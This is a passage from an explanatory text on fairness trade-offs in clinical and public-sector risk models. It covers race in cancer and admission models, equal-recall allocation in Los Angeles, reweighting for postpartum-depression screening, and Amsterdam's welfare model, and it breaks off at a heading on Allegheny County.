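The race-stratified model scored only 1 or 2 points lower than the race-neutral one in every group, and Khor and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences.

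For Hispanic patients, flagging everyone beat all four models. Among those the race-neutral model did not flag, 6.4 per cent had a recurrence, which is above the 5 per cent threshold for a flag, though the interval runs from 3.3 to 9.5 per cent, so this too could be chance. Flagging every Hispanic patient and using the race-neutral model for everyone else would widen the FPR gap to about 36 points, but Hispanic patients would be better off by the study's measure of benefit. When a flag brings extra care, a wide FPR gap is therefore weak evidence that the group with the higher rate is worse off.

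That conclusion assumes that closer surveillance helps people whose cancer has returned. *Follow-up intensity after colorectal cancer surgery* (Gutlic, Veres and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which one group had a CT scan and a blood test at 6, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months and the other only at 12 and 36 months. On those schedules, 128 more false positives would mean 384 extra rounds of tests, three for each person.

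The benefit of intensive follow-up is less clear. *Detection and treatment of peritoneal metastases in colon cancer* compared high-risk patients who received intensive follow-up in a trial, including exploratory keyhole surgery, with similar patients in routine care. Doctors found and treated more spread to the lining of the abdomen in the trial patients, but five-year survival did not differ. *Colonoscopy surveillance after colorectal cancer surgery* pooled five trials and found no association between follow-up with colonoscopy and the pattern of recurrences, although four of those trials enrolled patients between 1983 and 1994. If early detection rarely prolongs life, an exchange rate of 19 is too high and the extra false positives matter more.

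False positives can also change how doctors respond to flags. Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, tested a model that predicts death within 180 days and prompts a conversation about the patient's wishes for care. They prioritised equal recall over equalised odds because an unneeded conversation does little harm, while a missed one can leave a patient without end-of-life care. But they warn that a persistently higher FPR in one group could lead clinicians to ignore alerts for that group. Their model had an FPR between 28 and 32 per cent in every racial group they compared. The warning matters more for a model that flags 86 per cent of Hispanic patients without a recurrence, because its correct flags help patients only if doctors act on them.

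### Leaving race out of clinical models

Critics of using race in clinical models object that doing so treats a social category as a biological one and gives patients different care because of group averages. Defenders reply that where risks differ between groups, a model without race misjudges the minority groups most. Khor and colleagues side with the defenders in this case. They found that including race improved calibration for Black patients and narrowed the gaps in AUC, precision and FNR. They don't list the FPR among the improvements, and its gap tripled under the race-sensitive model.

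Diabetes provides a clearer case for including ethnicity. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that ordinary net benefit is zero in every group when nobody gets treatment, although a group with more disease suffers more from that policy. They propose a version that allows comparisons between groups:

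subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + (λ/N) × (true positives − [t/(1 − t)] × false positives)

N is the size of the group, and λ is the share of cases that treatment prevents. A group with no disease scores 1, and a group in which everyone develops the disease untreated scores 0.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied this to 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a British research database, using a model to refer people to a lifestyle programme if their predicted risk of diabetes reached 15 per cent. On a scale of 10,000, the score with no programme was 9,801 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people. Using a model that included ethnicity raised these scores to 9,808 and 9,435, so the gap shrank because Asian people, the worse-off group, gained more. Without ethnicity, the model underestimated Asian people's risk, and they gained less than half as much.

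Such gains can be small in dollar terms. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) estimates that including race is worth about $1.50 per person if a screening test costs $100. Including race changes the decision only for people near the cut-off, where the benefit and cost of a test are nearly equal.

In a Boston emergency department, including race in the model had the opposite effect. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used 376,211 visits to predict whether staff would admit the patient. Adding race cut recall from 54 to 43 per cent for Black patients and from 49 to 39 per cent for Hispanic patients, but left it at about 65 per cent for white patients. The FPR gap between white and Hispanic patients also grew, from 7 to 12 points.

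The effects run in opposite directions because of the base rates. In the cancer data, white patients had the lowest recurrence rate, so adding race lowered their estimated risks and raised everyone else's. In Boston, staff admitted 43 per cent of white patients and 25 per cent of Hispanic patients, so adding race lowered the estimates for Hispanic patients. The outcome in the Boston data is a past decision by hospital staff. If staff wrongly sent some Hispanic patients home, a model that includes race reproduces that error more closely than one that leaves it out.

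A hospital can still equalise error rates whether or not its model includes race. In the Boston data, d is about 1.3 for white patients and 1.2 to 1.3 for Hispanic patients under both models, so group-specific thresholds could nearly close both gaps.

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) examined whether a smaller recall gap improves patients' outcomes in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*. They studied UTICalc, a calculator doctors use to decide when to test a feverish young child for a urinary infection. The test usually requires a catheter. A 2022 revision removed race and added the child's history of infection and the duration of the fever. The recall gap between Black children and others fell from 44 to 14 points, but the expected value of the outcomes hardly changed. The sample was small and the recall estimates were very noisy. The researchers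 also valued outcomes by the medical bill, which is a poor measure of a child's discomfort or the harm from a missed infection.

### Scotland's emergency admission score

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year for about 80 per cent of Scotland's population. General practitioners use it to find patients who might benefit from preventive care. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (2024), Thoma, Rogers and colleagues examined the scores of almost 4.3 million people and argued against equalising errors between groups.

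Their "false negative rate" is the share of unflagged people who went on to have an emergency admission or die, and their "false positive rate" is one minus precision. By these measures, unflagged people had worse outcomes in towns than in the countryside, and flags were wrong more often in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived. These results can't be compared with the FNR and FPR gaps in the cancer study.

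SPARRA was well calibrated in most groups, though missing data made the results for ethnicity hard to interpret. Thoma and colleagues therefore favour one cut-off for everyone, as Corbett-Davies and Goel do, and their aim is to reach the people most likely to need emergency care. They argue that equalising the error rates would make the score less accurate, with "no obvious advantage to population well-being".

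The argument is sound for that aim, but a doctor's real aim is to prevent admissions, and some are much easier to prevent than others. Among people with scores under 10 per cent who were admitted or died, accidents, assaults and other external causes were especially common in men, people under 25 and people in the most deprived areas. Lowering the cut-off for those groups would flag many more people, and a general practitioner could do little to prevent most of the additional admissions and deaths it identified.

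A single cut-off also needs accurate risk estimates, and the race-neutral cancer model was poorly calibrated for Black patients.

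## Social services in Los Angeles: equal recall with 150 places

The cancer model flagged roughly three quarters of patients. The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which prosecutes misdemeanours, had places in its programme for only 150 of the 415,614 people it could choose from.

The office had set up a unit to help people who repeatedly return to court on minor charges. Prosecutors have heavy caseloads and poorly linked records, so they often know little about a person's history when a new case arrives. The unit intended to prepare a social-service plan for selected people before their next case, so that a prosecutor could offer it instead of an ordinary sentence. A research team that included Kit Rodolfa and Rayid Ghani built a model to predict who would have another case. About 18,300 people did, a base rate of 4.4 per cent.

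### Error rates when almost nobody gets a place

Simply selecting the 150 people with the highest scores gave a precision of 72.7 per cent, as 109 of them had a new case and 41 did not. The 109 were only 0.6 per cent of the 18,300 people with a new case, so the FNR was 99.4 per cent overall and above 99 per cent in every group. A better model could hardly have changed that, because recall would have been only 0.8 per cent even if all 150 people had gone on to have a new case.

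The FPR was about 0.01 per cent, because there were only 41 false positives among the 397,000 or so people without a new case, so an FPR gap measured in percentage points is bound to be tiny. If all 41 came from a group that made up a tenth of those people, that group's FPR would be 0.1 per cent and everyone else's would be zero. An auditor who allowed a gap of 1 percentage point would still pass the model.

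The FNR has the same problem. If recall is 0.4 per cent in one group and 0.8 per cent in another, the FNRs are almost identical, at 99.6 and 99.2 per cent, although a person with a new case is twice as likely to get help in the second group. The team therefore divided one group's recall by another's, as Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani explain in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), their follow-up to the Los Angeles study. They focus on recall because they regard such programmes as assistive.

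These ratios are sensitive to small changes because they are based on very few people. If a group has 20 true positives on the list, four more or four fewer would change its recall by a fifth.

### Choosing how many people to take from each group

The team equalises recall while keeping the total number of places fixed. They take an earlier cohort, whose outcomes the agency already knows, and rank the people in each group by score. For each person on a group's list, they calculate what the group's recall would be if the agency selected only that person and those ranked above them. In an invented example, 20 people in Group E and 10 in Group F have the outcome.

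| Rank within group | Group E: has the outcome | Group E: recall so far | Group F: has the outcome | Group F: recall so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 5% | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 10% | No | 10% |
| 3 | No | 10% | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | Yes | 15% | No | 20% |
| 5 | Yes | 20% | Yes | 30% |
| 6 | Yes | 25% | No | 30% |

Next, the method merges the two lists, sorts everyone by the recall figure instead of the score, and takes people from the top until the places run out. With nine places, it takes five people from Group E and four from Group F, and recall is 20 per cent in both. Recall never falls as a list gets longer, so apart from ties, only one split of a given number of places equalises recall.

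The agency then applies this split to the new cohort, whose outcomes it doesn't know yet, and selects the five highest-scoring people in Group E and the four highest-scoring in Group F. It reuses the number of people from each group rather than the score thresholds, because scores drift and an old threshold might select too many or too few people. Recall in the new cohort will be equal only to the extent that the model ranks people within each group about as well as it did before.

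### The options for the 150 places

Ghani later presented the choice as a "policy menu" in *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?* (2022). An agency can design for efficiency by selecting the people with the highest scores, for equality by giving each group equal recall, or for equity, which here means recall in proportion to each group's base rate. Ghani put the additional cost of choosing equality or equity at 2 per cent.

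With 150 places, equal recall lowered precision from 72.7 to 70.7 per cent, so the unit would have reached 106 people with a new case instead of 109.

Equal recall also reduced the number of Black people on the list. Their recall must have been higher than 150 places could provide for every group, and the places they lost went to groups with lower recall. This is awkward for a unit that wanted to reduce existing disparities in criminal justice. Black people's FPR cannot have risen with fewer places, but that is little benefit to them because a place on this list is mostly an advantage.

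Recall in proportion to the base rate answers a different idea of fairness, in which a group with greater need should get more than an equal chance. Suppose Groups G and H have 200,000 people each and base rates of 6 and 3 per cent, so that 12,000 and 6,000 people have a new case. If precision is 72 per cent in both groups, 150 places could be split like this:

| Rule | Places, Group G | Places, Group H | Recall, Group G | Recall, Group H |
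| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | 75 | 75 | 0.45% | 0.90% |
| Equal recall | 100 | 50 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Recall proportional to base rate | 120 | 30 | 0.72% | 0.36% |

The proportional rule counts the base rate twice. Group G has twice as many people with a new case, and each of them is twice as likely to get a place, so Group G gets four times as many places. The rule breaks FNR parity by design. Bell and colleagues cite the Los Angeles team's work as an example of a programme where a large disparity might be desirable, to over-represent a marginalised group.

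The argument for proportional recall is that it would bring the two groups' base rates closer together. If the plans work equally well for everyone, equal recall cuts new cases by the same percentage in both groups, so Group G's base rate stays at twice Group H's. But with 150 places, proportional recall would lower that ratio only from 2 to about 1.99, even if every plan succeeded. The choice between the rules would still matter to the people who gain or lose a place.

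The rule also treats a new case as a sign of need. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani warn that arrests are a distorted measure of crime. If police arrest people in one group more readily, that group's base rate rises, and the proportional rule gives it more help for a reason unrelated to need.

An agency with more money could keep everyone on the original list and add people from the groups whose recall falls short. In Los Angeles, this would have taken 218 places for equal recall and 228 for recall proportional to base rate, 45 and 52 per cent more than the unit's 150. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues note in *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) that adding places is often politically easier than asking a group to accept less. They also show that if the number of places is fixed, an agency that raises the recall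 of the worst-served group as far as possible ends up with equal recall, because it can keep moving places from groups with higher recall to groups with lower recall until they are equal.

### The same method in four other programmes

The loss of three people on a single list could have been due to chance. Rodolfa and colleagues tested the method on four more problems, three of them from work with governments. The fourth is a hypothetical programme to help teachers whose requests on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose might fail. They included it because its data are public.

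| Programme | Outcome predicted | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Areas with median income above and below $55,000 |
| School dropout prevention, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students over-age for their grade and others |
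| School crowdfunding, United States | Request not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | High-poverty schools and others |

For each programme, the researchers trained many models on past data, used the next cohort to choose the split between groups, and measured precision and recall on a later one. They repeated this over five to ten cohorts per programme. This is a stricter test than Oregon's, which used the same data to choose and test thresholds.

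Before any adjustment, recall was 50 per cent higher for white people than for others in Johnson County, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250 per cent. The adjustment removed most or all of the disparity in each programme, and precision changed by less than 1 percentage point. The p-values ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, but with so few cohorts a statistical test could easily miss a small loss, so the size of the changes is better evidence. In one Johnson County cohort, Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted every model they had trained, and precision fell by an average of 0.06 points. One point of precision is five people in Johnson County and a hundred students in El Salvador, so whether a change is "negligible" depends partly on the size of the programme.

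Small groups were harder to serve equally. When the researchers analysed Black and Hispanic people separately in Johnson County, white people's recall was 40 to 100 per cent higher than Black people's before the adjustment and nearly equal after it. The results for Hispanic people, about 11 per cent of each cohort, also improved but varied much more between cohorts. Picking the best model separately for each group made the problem worse. A model can look excellent on a few dozen people by chance, and the agency then reserves too few places for that group. In an experiment that varied the Hispanic share of the population, separate models caught up with a single model for everyone only once that share passed 20 per cent.

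Lamba and colleagues compared the method with alternatives on the same four problems. Removing the sensitive attribute from the data reduced the disparity in two of them, had no effect in San Jose and made the disparity slightly worse in Johnson County. Resampling the training data had similarly inconsistent results. Choosing the fairest model from a large set nearly halved precision in the crowdfunding problem and still left a recall ratio of 1.27 in Johnson County. A method that builds equal FNRs into training had little effect on the disparity in three problems and made it worse in the fourth, because it equalises the rates at the model's default threshold, while the agency uses a much higher one. Only the approaches that set a separate cut-off for each group worked in all four problems.

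### Why so few true positives were lost

When an agency moves places from one group to another, it loses true positives only to the extent that the people it drops were more likely to have the outcome than the people it adds:

true positives lost = places moved × (share with the outcome among those dropped − share among those added)

If Los Angeles had moved 30 places, for example, a loss of three people would mean a difference of 10 percentage points, such as 65 per cent against 55. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that small capacity keeps this difference small. When an agency can serve only the very top of a ranking, many people just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to have the outcome as those just above it. Recall is also so low that a few extra true positives can equalise it between groups, even when the ratio is large. In the example of Groups G and H, doubling Group H's recall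 from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent takes 18 more true positives.

They expect larger losses where programmes have more places, because the agency then goes further down the ranking and has to move more people to close the same gap. They also expect larger losses where the model predicts much less well for one group. Both are hypotheses, and later work supports the second better than the first.

### Why the impossibility results still hold

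Carnegie Mellon University announced the follow-up study in 2021 with the quotation "You actually can get both", meaning accuracy and fairness. The study does not refute Chouldechova or Kleinberg and colleagues, whose results are about whether several rates can be equal across groups at the same time. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised one rate, recall, and then measured precision over the whole list. Chouldechova's identity does not rule out an agency doing this without losing precision.

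With equal recall, precision is also equal, but the false positive rates (FPRs) differ. Of the people selected, 72 of 100 in Group G and 36 of 50 in Group H have a new case, so precision is 72 per cent in both groups. The false positives are 28 of the 188,000 people without a new case in Group G and 14 of the 194,000 in Group H, giving FPRs of 0.015 and 0.007 per cent. People without a new case are therefore about twice as likely to be selected in Group G as in Group H.

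The FPR gap is less than 0.01 percentage points, which is within any practical tolerance. Gaps in percentage points shrink as capacity falls, which is also why short lists passed Bell and colleagues' tests, but ratios don't. Since the Los Angeles team had good reason to judge recall by ratios, it would be inconsistent to judge the FPR only by points. The better reason to accept an unequal FPR here is that a false positive mostly takes up the time the unit spends writing a plan, and only 41 people were affected.

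### When equal recall is expensive

Goethals and colleagues measured how much precision is lost by equalising recall on six datasets, at every capacity from 1 to 100 per cent of people. Averaged over all capacities, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 points, which broadly supports the follow-up study. But the loss varied a lot around these averages. In four of the six datasets, it was greatest when capacity was low, the opposite of what Rodolfa and colleagues had suggested. Goethals and colleagues conclude that equal recall sacrifices little precision at low capacity only if the base rate is much higher than the share of people served and the model is good enough. Los Angeles met both conditions, with a base rate about 120 times the share served and a precision of 73 per cent. Most of their datasets are standard benchmarks and not records from programmes with limited places, so they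 are better evidence that the loss can vary than of how much precision a typical agency would lose.

The choice of measure can make the loss from requiring equal recall look small. If an agency serves a share r of people and the base rate is b, overall recall can't fall by more than r/b. In Los Angeles that limit is 0.8 of a percentage point, so requiring equal recall could not have lowered overall recall by more than that, even if nobody on the list had a new case. Precision has no such limit and can fall all the way to zero. The 2-point loss of precision is therefore more informative than a small loss of recall would have been.

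Goethals and colleagues also tested the effect of adding random noise to an income dataset. When they added noise to everyone's data, enforcing equal recall reduced performance less than before, because the model got worse for both groups and the difference between them shrank. When they added noise only to the data of women, the disadvantaged group, enforcing equal recall reduced performance more, and this loss grew faster than the loss from enforcing demographic parity.

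In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026), Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the loss from requiring equal recall has no upper limit. Suppose two groups have equal size and equal base rates, but 80 per cent of the people selected from the first group have the outcome and only 20 per cent of those selected from the second, because the agency knows less about them. Without a fairness rule, all 150 places go to the first group and reach 120 people with the outcome. Equal recall requires the same number of true positives from each group, so the first group gets 30 places and the second gets 120. Each group then has 24 true positives, and the total falls from 120 to 48. If precision in the second group were close to zero, nearly all the places would go to that group and the programme would reach almost nobody with the outcome.

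They propose a weaker rule, achievable equal opportunity, which compares each group's true positives with the number the group would have if it received every place. In the example, those maximums are 120 and 30. Giving each group 75 places produces 60 and 15 true positives, half of each maximum and 75 in total. With two groups, this rule always keeps at least half of the true positives that the agency could reach without a fairness condition. However, recall in the first group is four times recall in the second, so the people the agency knows least about are still the most likely to be missed.

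## Screening for postpartum depression: equality reached by missing more cases

In Los Angeles, the team working with the City Attorney's Office equalised recall by choosing how many people to take from each group's ranking. Developers can also intervene earlier, often by reweighting the training data so that some records count for more. When researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in the same city, did this for models that predict postpartum depression, the FNR gap between minority and white patients almost closed. Later simulations suggest that such a gap can close largely because the model misses more cases in the group at higher risk.

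### How reweighting works

Kamiran and Calders, in *Data preprocessing techniques*, proposed the method in 2012. Each record gets a weight that depends only on the person's group and recorded outcome:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) / share of people with both

The numerator is the share of people who would be in the group and have the outcome if group and outcome were unrelated. For people without the outcome, the formula uses the corresponding shares of people without it. Groups A and B from the earlier examples have 1,000 members each and base rates of 40 and 20 per cent, so 30 per cent of all 2,000 people have the outcome. People in Group A with the outcome make up 20 per cent of the total, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75.

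| | People | Weight | Weighted number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, has the outcome | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| Group A, does not | 600 | 1.17 | 700 |
| Group B, has the outcome | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Group B, does not | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |

In the weighted data both groups have a base rate of 30 per cent, so a model trained on them underestimates risk in Group A and overestimates it in Group B. If the model includes group membership, reweighting multiplies each person's estimated odds by the overall odds divided by the group's odds, which is 0.64 for Group A and 1.71 for Group B. A person whose true risk is 40 per cent would get an estimate of 30 per cent in Group A or 53 per cent in Group B.

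In Example 1, with the cut-off at 40 per cent risk, the false negative rate is 23 per cent in Group A and 46 per cent in Group B. Reweighting makes both rates 32 per cent and narrows the gap between the shares of each group flagged from 27 percentage points to 11.

The FNRs become equal in this example only because the two groups have the same ROC curve. The formula does not involve errors. Kamiran and Calders wanted demographic parity. In their example of ten job applicants, four of the five men but only two of the five women had the favourable outcome. They treated that difference as discrimination to remove from the data, and the weights remove it by making the base rates equal.

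Reweighting may therefore not help an agency that wants FNR parity. Groups C and D had FNRs of 15.9 and 30.9 per cent when half of each group had the outcome. Because their base rates are equal, every weight is 1 and reweighting leaves the gap unchanged. In the colorectal cancer study, Hispanic patients had both a higher recurrence rate and a higher FNR than white patients. Reweighting would tend to lower Hispanic patients' estimated risks and widen the FNR gap.

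### The models at Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai asks patients to fill in a depression questionnaire within days of giving birth, and refers those who screen positive to social workers. Wong, Saini and colleagues used the records of 19,430 patients to predict who would screen positive (*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, 2024). They trained three types of model on data such as age, race, insurance, complications of the birth and earlier mental health diagnoses. Because the hospital switched questionnaires in 2022, they analysed the results from each questionnaire separately.

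The models predicted questionnaire results rather than diagnoses, because diagnoses depend on who gets care. Women from minority groups are less likely to be screened and treated, so a model trained on diagnoses can underestimate their risk. Minority patients had 38 to 47 per cent higher odds of a positive questionnaire result than non-Hispanic white patients.

The models ranked patients only modestly well, with average AUCs between 0.61 and 0.64 before reweighting and between 0.60 and 0.62 after it. Reweighting changed the differences between groups far more than it changed the AUCs. The table gives these differences, averaged across minority groups, models and questionnaires, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

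| Minority patients minus white patients | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | +23.8 points (23.1 to 24.4) | +2.2 points (1.7 to 2.6) |
| FNR | −18.4 points (−19.5 to −17.4) | +1.8 points (0.8 to 2.8) |

Before reweighting, the models flagged minority patients more often than white patients and missed fewer of their positive screens. After reweighting, the models flagged both groups at nearly the same rate, although minority patients screened positive more often. They also missed positive screens slightly more often among minority patients than among white patients. Wong and colleagues warn that reweighting may bring back the bias they had tried to avoid by choosing questionnaire results.

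The main article gives no FPRs, but the FPR gap must have been close to the gap in the shares of patients flagged, because most patients don't have the outcome. *Computer adaptive testing strategies for the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS)* (Wong, Accortt and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 12 per cent of patients at the same hospital screened positive on the newer questionnaire. On that basis, the FPR was roughly 24 percentage points higher for minority patients before reweighting and 2 points higher after. Both gaps narrowed, as they did in Oregon.

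The original models were unfair to white patients by the standard of FNR parity, because they missed depression more often in those patients. The hospital could have lowered the threshold only for white patients, but with models this weak, that would have produced many more false positives. In the bell-curve model of scores, with an AUC of 0.62, raising recall by 18 points also raises the FPR by about 18 points. If 10 per cent of white patients screen positive, the hospital would find 18 more cases per 1,000 white patients and wrongly flag about 160 more people.

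The article also gives only the differences between groups, so readers can't tell how much of the narrowing came from missing more minority patients and how much from missing fewer white ones.

### Who pays for the smaller gap

Wong, three colleagues from that study and two other researchers took up this question in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. They simulated the data, so they knew every person's true outcome. Each dataset had 10,000 people in two groups, and the outcome depended on group membership and three other variables. They generated 3,000 datasets for each of six conditions, which differed in base rates and group sizes. They trained models with and without weights on 70 per cent of the people and tested them on the rest.

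In the condition closest to the hospital's, the minority made up 20 per cent of the population and had a base rate of 13.5 per cent, against 10 per cent for the majority. Reweighting raised the minority's FNR from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The majority's FNR fell only from about 41 to 39 per cent. The gap narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, and the rise in the minority's FNR accounts for 74 per cent of the narrowing.

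The cost to the group with the higher base rate shrinks as the group gets larger:

| Size of the higher-risk group | Change in its log-odds | Rise in its FNR | More missed per 10,000 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of people | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% of people | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 |
| 80% of people | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

Reweighting moves every group's estimates towards the overall base rate. A large group mostly determines that rate, so its estimates hardly move, while a small group's estimates move further. At Cedars-Sinai, Black patients were 7 per cent of the sample and Hispanic white patients 10 per cent.

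Reweighting changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points. In a population of 10,000, the reweighted model misses about 16 more people in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority, so the total number of missed cases is almost the same. This shift is a serious objection to reweighting if the minority already gets less care, as with postpartum depression, but a hospital that wants equal FNRs for their own sake could accept it.

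The researchers also calculated FPRs but don't list them, though they can be estimated from the other figures. The minority's FPR fell from about 3.8 to 3.0 per cent, and the majority's rose from about 2.9 to 3.2. The majority began with the higher FNR and the lower FPR, so both gaps narrowed.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* describes the method as a demographic-parity intervention that developers apply to a different problem. In its own results, though, reweighting removed four fifths of the FNR gap but only halved the gap between the shares of each group flagged, from 4.1 points to 2.1. In the simulated data, members of the minority had twice the odds of the outcome that otherwise identical members of the majority had. Reweighting cancels only the difference between the groups' overall odds, a factor of about 1.4, so the model still flagged the minority more often.

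The minority's FNR rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points in all six types of model in the study. Decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions, had an FNR gap of only 0.3 points in this condition before reweighting and a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterward. The simulated models were much better than real ones, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.96. A weak model's estimates tend to cluster, so the same change in the odds can move many more people across the threshold. This may be why the gap in the shares flagged changed by more than 20 points at Cedars-Sinai but by only 2 in the simulations.

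### When the records undercount cases

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. Suppose 20 per cent of people in each of two equally large groups are depressed, but doctors record every case in the first group and only half the cases in the second. The recorded base rates are then 20 and 10 per cent. A model trained on these records predicts an average risk of 10 per cent for the second group, half the true rate. Reweighting brings both averages to 15 per cent, which is closer to the true rate for the second group but further from it for the first.

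If the true base rates were 20 and 10 per cent, the records would look the same, but reweighting would make the second group's estimates too high. A developer can't use the records, or error rates calculated from them, to tell which situation is real.

Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, faced this problem with a model that an academic medical centre planned to use. The model predicts diagnoses of postpartum depression recorded in billing codes and clinicians' notes. A flag would prompt measures such as patient education or referral to a social worker. In the centre's 2019 data, the recorded rate was about 14 per cent for White patients and 7 per cent for all other patients. At Cedars-Sinai, where the outcome was a questionnaire result, minority patients had the higher rate. Underdiagnosis of minority patients at the first centre would produce this contrast, but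 the contrast doesn't prove it because the hospitals serve different people.

Liu and colleagues compared five corrections, three of which used reweighting. They mostly published differences and ratios between groups, so the rates below are approximate and derived from those figures. The cut-off is a risk of 30 per cent.

| 2019 data | Original model | Race left out, model retrained | Race left out, data reweighted |
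| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FNR, White | 3% | 4% | 32% |
| FNR, non-White | 9% | 9% | 38% |
| FPR, White | 18% | 6% | 3% |
| FPR, non-White | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Share flagged, White | 29% | 18% | 12% |
| Share flagged, non-White | 12% | 9% | 6% |

Reweighting nearly closed the FPR gap but left the FNR gap at about 6 points, and the model missed several times more recorded cases in both groups than before. The share of non-White patients flagged halved, even though their likelihood of being flagged rose from 40 to 49 per cent of that of White patients. At this cut-off, reweighting is unlikely to have helped the undiagnosed patients it might in theory have reached.

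Part of the drop in recall came from the choice of threshold. The AUC stayed at 0.96, so the reweighted model still ranked patients well, and a lower threshold would probably have recovered much of the lost recall. Liu and colleagues chose to leave race out and retrain the model without weights, because they considered a missed patient worse than an unneeded referral and because reviewers at the health system doubted that clinicians would know what to do with race as a predictor. The researchers acknowledge that if non-White patients are underdiagnosed, the chosen model could perpetuate the disparity.

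Reweighting reduced bias more than leaving race out did in other data, which came from Black and White women insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, summarises the study in *Comparison of methods to reduce bias from clinical prediction models*. Wong and colleagues note that the corrected models still predicted a higher risk for White women, and they attribute this to unequal access to diagnosis and treatment.

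A better record of who is depressed would address the cause. Wong and colleagues (2025) simulated a version of the ten-item questionnaire that picks each question based on previous answers and typically stops after five or six. It missed 5.5 to 9 per cent of the patients the full version flags, with no significant difference between racial groups. A shorter form could make it practical to screen more people. However, this comparison can't reveal cases that both versions miss, and earlier studies found that low-income Black women report milder symptoms than other women with the same diagnosis.

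### Whether corrections hold up on other data

Liu and colleagues also tested their models on 37,673 patients from a wider research network, where White and non-White patients had almost equal recorded rates of depression. The original model flagged non-White patients 7 per cent less often than White patients. One of the reweighted versions flagged them 35 per cent more often, presumably because its weights came from the medical centre, where the recorded rates differed widely.

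*Reweighting is not Harmless* suggests group-specific thresholds as an alternative. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested such thresholds in eight evaluations, two of which used the same law school data. The evaluations covered fields including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. They targeted demographic parity and, separately, equalised odds, so they are only indirect evidence about FNR parity.

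When the aim was demographic parity and the gap between groups in the share flagged was above 20 points, the thresholds narrowed it in 9 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The five failures had more to do with measurement than with the thresholds. In the COMPAS data, for example, the gap was the difference between the highest and lowest shares flagged among six racial groups, and the test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Once Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed for every COMPAS model. The thresholds failed for a model of pupils' results because Narla had chosen them on the records used to train the model. When they were chosen on separate records, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7 instead of rising to 36.3.

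When the gap started below 5 points, the correction widened it in three of four cases, though never by much more than 2 points. This result and those for the decision trees in the simulations are a modest reason not to correct a model whose gap is already small.

Parity can also come from flagging far more people. One of Narla's lending models originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction, the ratio was close to 1, but the model predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in all four groups, up from under 4 per cent. Only 20 per cent defaulted. Some of the increase came from the software's rule for choosing thresholds, which gives equal weight to accuracy among people who default and people who don't.

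Amsterdam reweighted the training data for Smart Check, its welfare model, and then used the model on real applications. Caseworkers had labelled non-Western applicants worthy of investigation more often, so the city gave those records less weight and gave more to the records of non-Western applicants without the label. It did the reverse for Western applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that, after reweighting, the share of people wrongly flagged was almost equal on earlier applications, although the FPR gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the pilot then processed nearly 1,600 new applications. On these, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men, both the opposite of the first version's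 bias. The weights may have overcorrected, as in the research network, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones; nobody has established the cause. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023 and returned to using caseworkers. Its own earlier analysis had found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

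## Allegheny County's screening tool: errors of people and model together

Most of the error rates so far describe what happens if an agency acts on every flag. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff see a family's risk score but make the final decision, and they often override the score. Families are therefore affected by errors in the staff's decisions, which the score only partly influences. Researchers have compared those decisions before and after the county introduced the score to see whether errors became less common or more equal.

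### From a score to an investigation

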